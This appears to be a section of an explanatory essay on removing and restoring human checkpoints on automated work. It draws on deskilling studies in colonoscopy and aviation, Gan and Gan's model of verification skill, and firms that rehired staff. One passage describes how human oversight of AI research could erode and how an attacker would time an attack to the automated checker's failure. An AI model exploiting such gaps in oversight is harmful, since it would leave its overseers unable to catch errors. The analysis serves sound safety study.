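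AI research is the worst exception. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in the code that trains a model may be impossible to detect once the model exists, and that a lab that does find it may have to retrain the model. If the flaw makes the model less safe, the model's users and the public bear much of the harm. This code is more like a mammogram than a shell command on three of the table's four counts, but not on the fourth, because no outside body has to agree before a lab stops reading it. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development work by August 2026, where "leading" means that a person still approves the results but doesn't have to understand them.

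## Can a removed checkpoint be put back?

A lab that stops reading its AI's code, or an insurer that dismisses its claims clerks, may later want to restore human review. It usually can, but doing so takes time and often costs more than removing the review did. Much depends on whether it still employs people who can do the work.

### Why removal and restoration cost different amounts

The insurer can remove the clerks by redesigning the ledger once, but restoring them requires a second redesign and a screen on which a clerk can inspect and stop a payment. The insurer also needs people who can still do the job after years without trainees, and by then its rivals set their prices on the assumption that no one checks payments.

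Suppose the insurer handles a million claims a year and makes a change only if it recovers the cost within two years. As before, the check costs $0.40 a claim, and clerks catch 60% of errors that cost $50 each. If removal costs $400,000, the insurer dismisses the clerks once the error rate falls below about 0.7%. If restoration costs $600,000, it brings them back only when the error rate rises above about 2.3%. Between those rates, it makes no change. Two insurers with identical software could therefore differ for years, one with clerks and one without, because the error rate at one of them once fell below 0.7%. If the new clerks caught only 40% of errors, the rate would have to reach 3.5% before the insurer restored the check.

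### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

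The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since its plausible range runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI during those months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused some or all of the fall.

The number of examinations nearly doubled after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the study's adjustments for age and sex missed. Busier doctors may also have spent less time looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report inspection time, which can strongly affect what doctors find. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest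 falls, as one would expect if those rates were partly luck.

The study also found that, with the AI switched on, the same centres detected adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. This is hard to interpret because randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection. Either the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas even with the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer of them.

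*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI, and a Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, and their rate after losing it was not significantly different from where they started.

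Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days, so they may have got into the habit of waiting for it to point things out. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this effect fades once the AI is gone. That would help anyone restoring a check, but not on the day the AI fails without warning. The Norwegian result is also uncertain, because the plausible range for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and some of the inexperienced ones did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

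### Pilots without the autopilot

Researchers have studied the same problem in airline pilots for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, although few regularly practised without any automatic guidance.

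The pilots did much worse at the mental side of flying. All 16 had once trained thoroughly in navigating by radio beacon, and none still practised it. Without the flight computer, only one flew an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. In another test, the researchers disabled the warnings about faulty instruments and made the altimeter lag. Every pilot noticed something was wrong, but five didn't compare the reading with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. This is discouraging for human checkpoints, because a person who oversees a machine relies mostly on this kind of mental skill.

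Casner and colleagues didn't test the same pilots before they began to rely on automation, so the study can't measure how much skill the pilots had lost. Comparisons between pilots provide a little evidence. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline transport licence when they flew basic manoeuvres on instruments alone.

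*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared pilots who were flying regularly with others who had been away for up to two years. Knowledge of how the automatic systems work seemed especially likely to fade, but time away didn't fully account for the decline. The study had only eight pilots in each group, so it could easily have missed part of the effect of time away.

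### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

If skill fades without practice, an organisation could pay to keep its people in practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why an organisation may have less reason to do this as its automated checker improves.

In the model, an organisation tries to catch a particular kind of error. It has three sources of evidence: basic tests that anyone could run, the automated checker, and the skill of its people. At a false-alarm rate of 5%,

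chance of catching an error = Φ(√(basic tests + checker + skill) − 1.645),

where Φ is the function that turns a position on the bell curve into a probability. Skill fades by 15% a period unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The checker sometimes fails, and then contributes nothing. The organisation foresees all this and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost, including the harm from missed errors. The table gives the simulated results for three checkers, each of which fails after a long period of working normally.

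| | Weak checker | Middling checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| After 5 periods without it | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| After 10 periods without it | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

This pattern follows from the formula. If the organisation with the strong checker kept as much skill as the one with the weak checker, it would catch about 99.9% of errors on ordinary days instead of 99.3%, which is too small a gain to justify the practice. If the organisation with the weak checker let its skill fall to the other's level, it would catch only about 53% of errors on ordinary days. It needs the skill every day, so it keeps practising, and its people are ready when the checker fails.

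This result does not come from carelessness, or from selfishness, since the organisation bears the full harm from its errors. Its choice makes sense on average, because over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. During failures alone, however, the organisation with the strong checker misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. An organisation that bears only part of the harm does worse. With the middling checker and 30% of the harm, it catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% if it bore all the harm.

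These results come from a model, with numbers Gan and Gan chose for illustration. The recovery in the table is probably too quick for many jobs, because the simulation lets new training take effect after a single period. The main result also assumes that skill and the checker are substitutes. A tool that turned up evidence only an expert could interpret might make expertise more valuable. The findings on colonoscopy and flying fit the model but don't test it. Gan and Gan propose testing it by giving a checking tool to teams in random order and regularly measuring how each team performs without it.

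The paper also applies the idea to AI safety. If AI systems increasingly check AI research, the people who could check it unaided may lose practice in the same way. An attacker who could choose when to strike would wait for the automated checker to fail. In the simulation, 78.5% of errors would then get past the organisation with the strong checker.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

If a firm plans to retrain people only after a checker fails, the retraining can't protect decisions made before it takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill the firm needs beforehand. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods for new training to help. If its skill starts at 1, it falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods, all below the requirement. To still have 1 in the third period, the firm must start with 1/0.9³, or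 about 1.37. If training took eight periods to help, it would need to start with about 2.09.

This sum assumes that people don't regain skill by checking manually during the failure, and that no trainees are already in training. A firm with trainees about to qualify needs a smaller reserve, but one that stopped hiring juniors when it automated has no trainees. The reserve also depends on how long each failure lasts, so two checkers that work equally often can require different reserves. If the checker never fails for more than one period at a time, a level of 1 is enough.

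A firm that has no reserve when a failure begins can still catch more errors by flagging cases more readily. If the organisation with the strong checker accepts false alarms in 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, it catches 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%. The insurer would then hold up many more honest claims.

### Firms that brought people back

In spring 2025 Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, began commercial freight runs in Texas with nobody in the driver's seat. Less than three weeks later it put an observer in that seat, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Paccar, which made the trucks, had asked for the observer because they contained prototype parts. Aurora maintained in *Updating our driverless operations* that safety didn't require the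 change. The observer would not operate the truck, and the software would handle even pulling over.

Putting a person back in the driver's seat was easy because the truck still had that seat, and an observer had already been riding in the back on some trips. This barely restored the human check. The person could presumably brake in an emergency, but Aurora gave them no duty to do so.

It also didn't stop Aurora's move to driverless freight. By June 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles autonomously, and the freight company Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 of them (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026). In July, Aurora introduced a new generation of driverless trucks with another manufacturer, International (Lockridge, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, 2026). Aurora's production partner, Roush, was aiming for a rate of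 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). Paccar's objection concerned parts in its own vehicles, so it presumably didn't apply to the International trucks.

A better-known reversal, at the payments company Klarna, had more to do with service. *The Doorman Fallacy* (Petridis, 2026) describes how Klarna said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The company froze hiring, and its workforce shrank by about 22%, mostly because it didn't replace people who left. In 2025 it began hiring human agents again and moved some engineers and marketing staff into customer support. Its chief executive admitted that the AI was cheaper but gave worse results.

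Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 redundancies after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had cut calls by about 2,000 a week. The staff union said calls were rising and team leaders were having to answer phones. After the union challenged the bank at Australia's employment tribunal, the bank called the redundancies an "error" and cancelled them. The workers could have their old jobs back, move to other roles or leave with a payment. Klarna and the bank both brought back people to talk to customers, not to review what the AI had told them.

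Ford came closer to restoring a check. Petridis reports that the company rehired hundreds of experienced engineers to deal with quality problems that its automated systems couldn't solve. Amazon added a real check when it required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes, and so did Cruise when it put drivers back in some of its cars. All three companies could find people who already had the skills they needed. Ford's engineers had done such work before, Amazon's were still on staff, and many people can drive.

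Surveys suggest that reversals are common. In figures Petridis cites from the recruitment firm Robert Half, about 32% of American hiring managers who had cut roles mainly because of AI later rehired for the same or similar roles. In a survey by the workforce firm Careerminds, a third of employers spent more on restaffing than they had saved. Both firms sell services connected with hiring or layoffs, and the surveys cover all kinds of jobs, not only oversight roles.

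They are also a poor guide to how often firms restore checks. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank learned they had gone too far because customers complained and calls kept coming in. An insurer that removes its clerk gets no such signal if the clerk mainly caught overpayments, since few customers complain about being paid too much. Firms are therefore probably slower to notice that they need to restore a check than to notice a shortage of phone staff.

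### Rules that require practice

Some regulators require regular practice rather than waiting to find out whether skills have faded. According to Gan and Gan, the operator of an American nuclear reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

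Such rules help only if they cover the skill that is fading. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, yet most couldn't navigate reliably without the computer. Requiring three landings doesn't address that problem. The reactor rules are stronger because they combine regular work with a test and a supervised return to duty.

Voluntary practice seems less dependable. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA had no good way to know how often pilots did so. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) also reports that many pilots fear setting off alerts in the systems that monitor their flying, which gives them a reason to avoid flying by hand.

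Gan and Gan suggest that other organisations adopt three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of checking without the machine, a regular test on cases with known answers, and supervision for anyone who falls behind. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch rather than on hours worked.

### Paying for a reserve or rebuilding later

A reserve can be cheap if the people in it have other work. Suppose the insurer moves its clerks to disputed claims but has each of them spend one day a month deciding ordinary claims without the system. It also keeps the approver field in its ledger. At the earlier figures, the clerks' time for a million claims costs $300,000 a year, so one day a month, about a twentieth of that time, costs about $15,000. Tests with planted errors might bring the total to $30,000.

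If a new kind of fraud pushed the system's error rate to 5%, clerks who had stayed in practice could return to checking at once. Without them, the insurer would pay $600,000 to restore the role and, if that took a year, would also lose $1.1 million in net savings from checking. The reserve is therefore worth having if such a failure is expected more than about once in 57 years. This estimate leaves out the cost of neglecting disputed claims in the meantime, and the threshold would change a lot if the fraud were milder or the insurer could fix its software within a month.

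The model gives a similar result. If the organisation with the strong checker must be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails, its total costs rise by about 15%. It still spends about a third less than the organisation with the middling checker, so the requirement offsets only a small part of the savings from the stronger checker.

Some firms may start to count the cost of restoring human oversight before they automate. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) score each role partly on this cost in *When Not to Automate*, a proposal from the Spanish bank Santander's AI laboratory. In their example, restoring oversight to loan approvals in Britain would cost €200,000. But they chose the score's weights by agreement among themselves, and the score treats all costs above €500,000 the same.

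A firm that can safely stop work needs a smaller reserve, or none. The insurer could hold back all but the simplest payments for a few weeks while it retrained people, though this would anger some customers. But a crew whose navigation computer fails in flight has to manage with the skills it already has.
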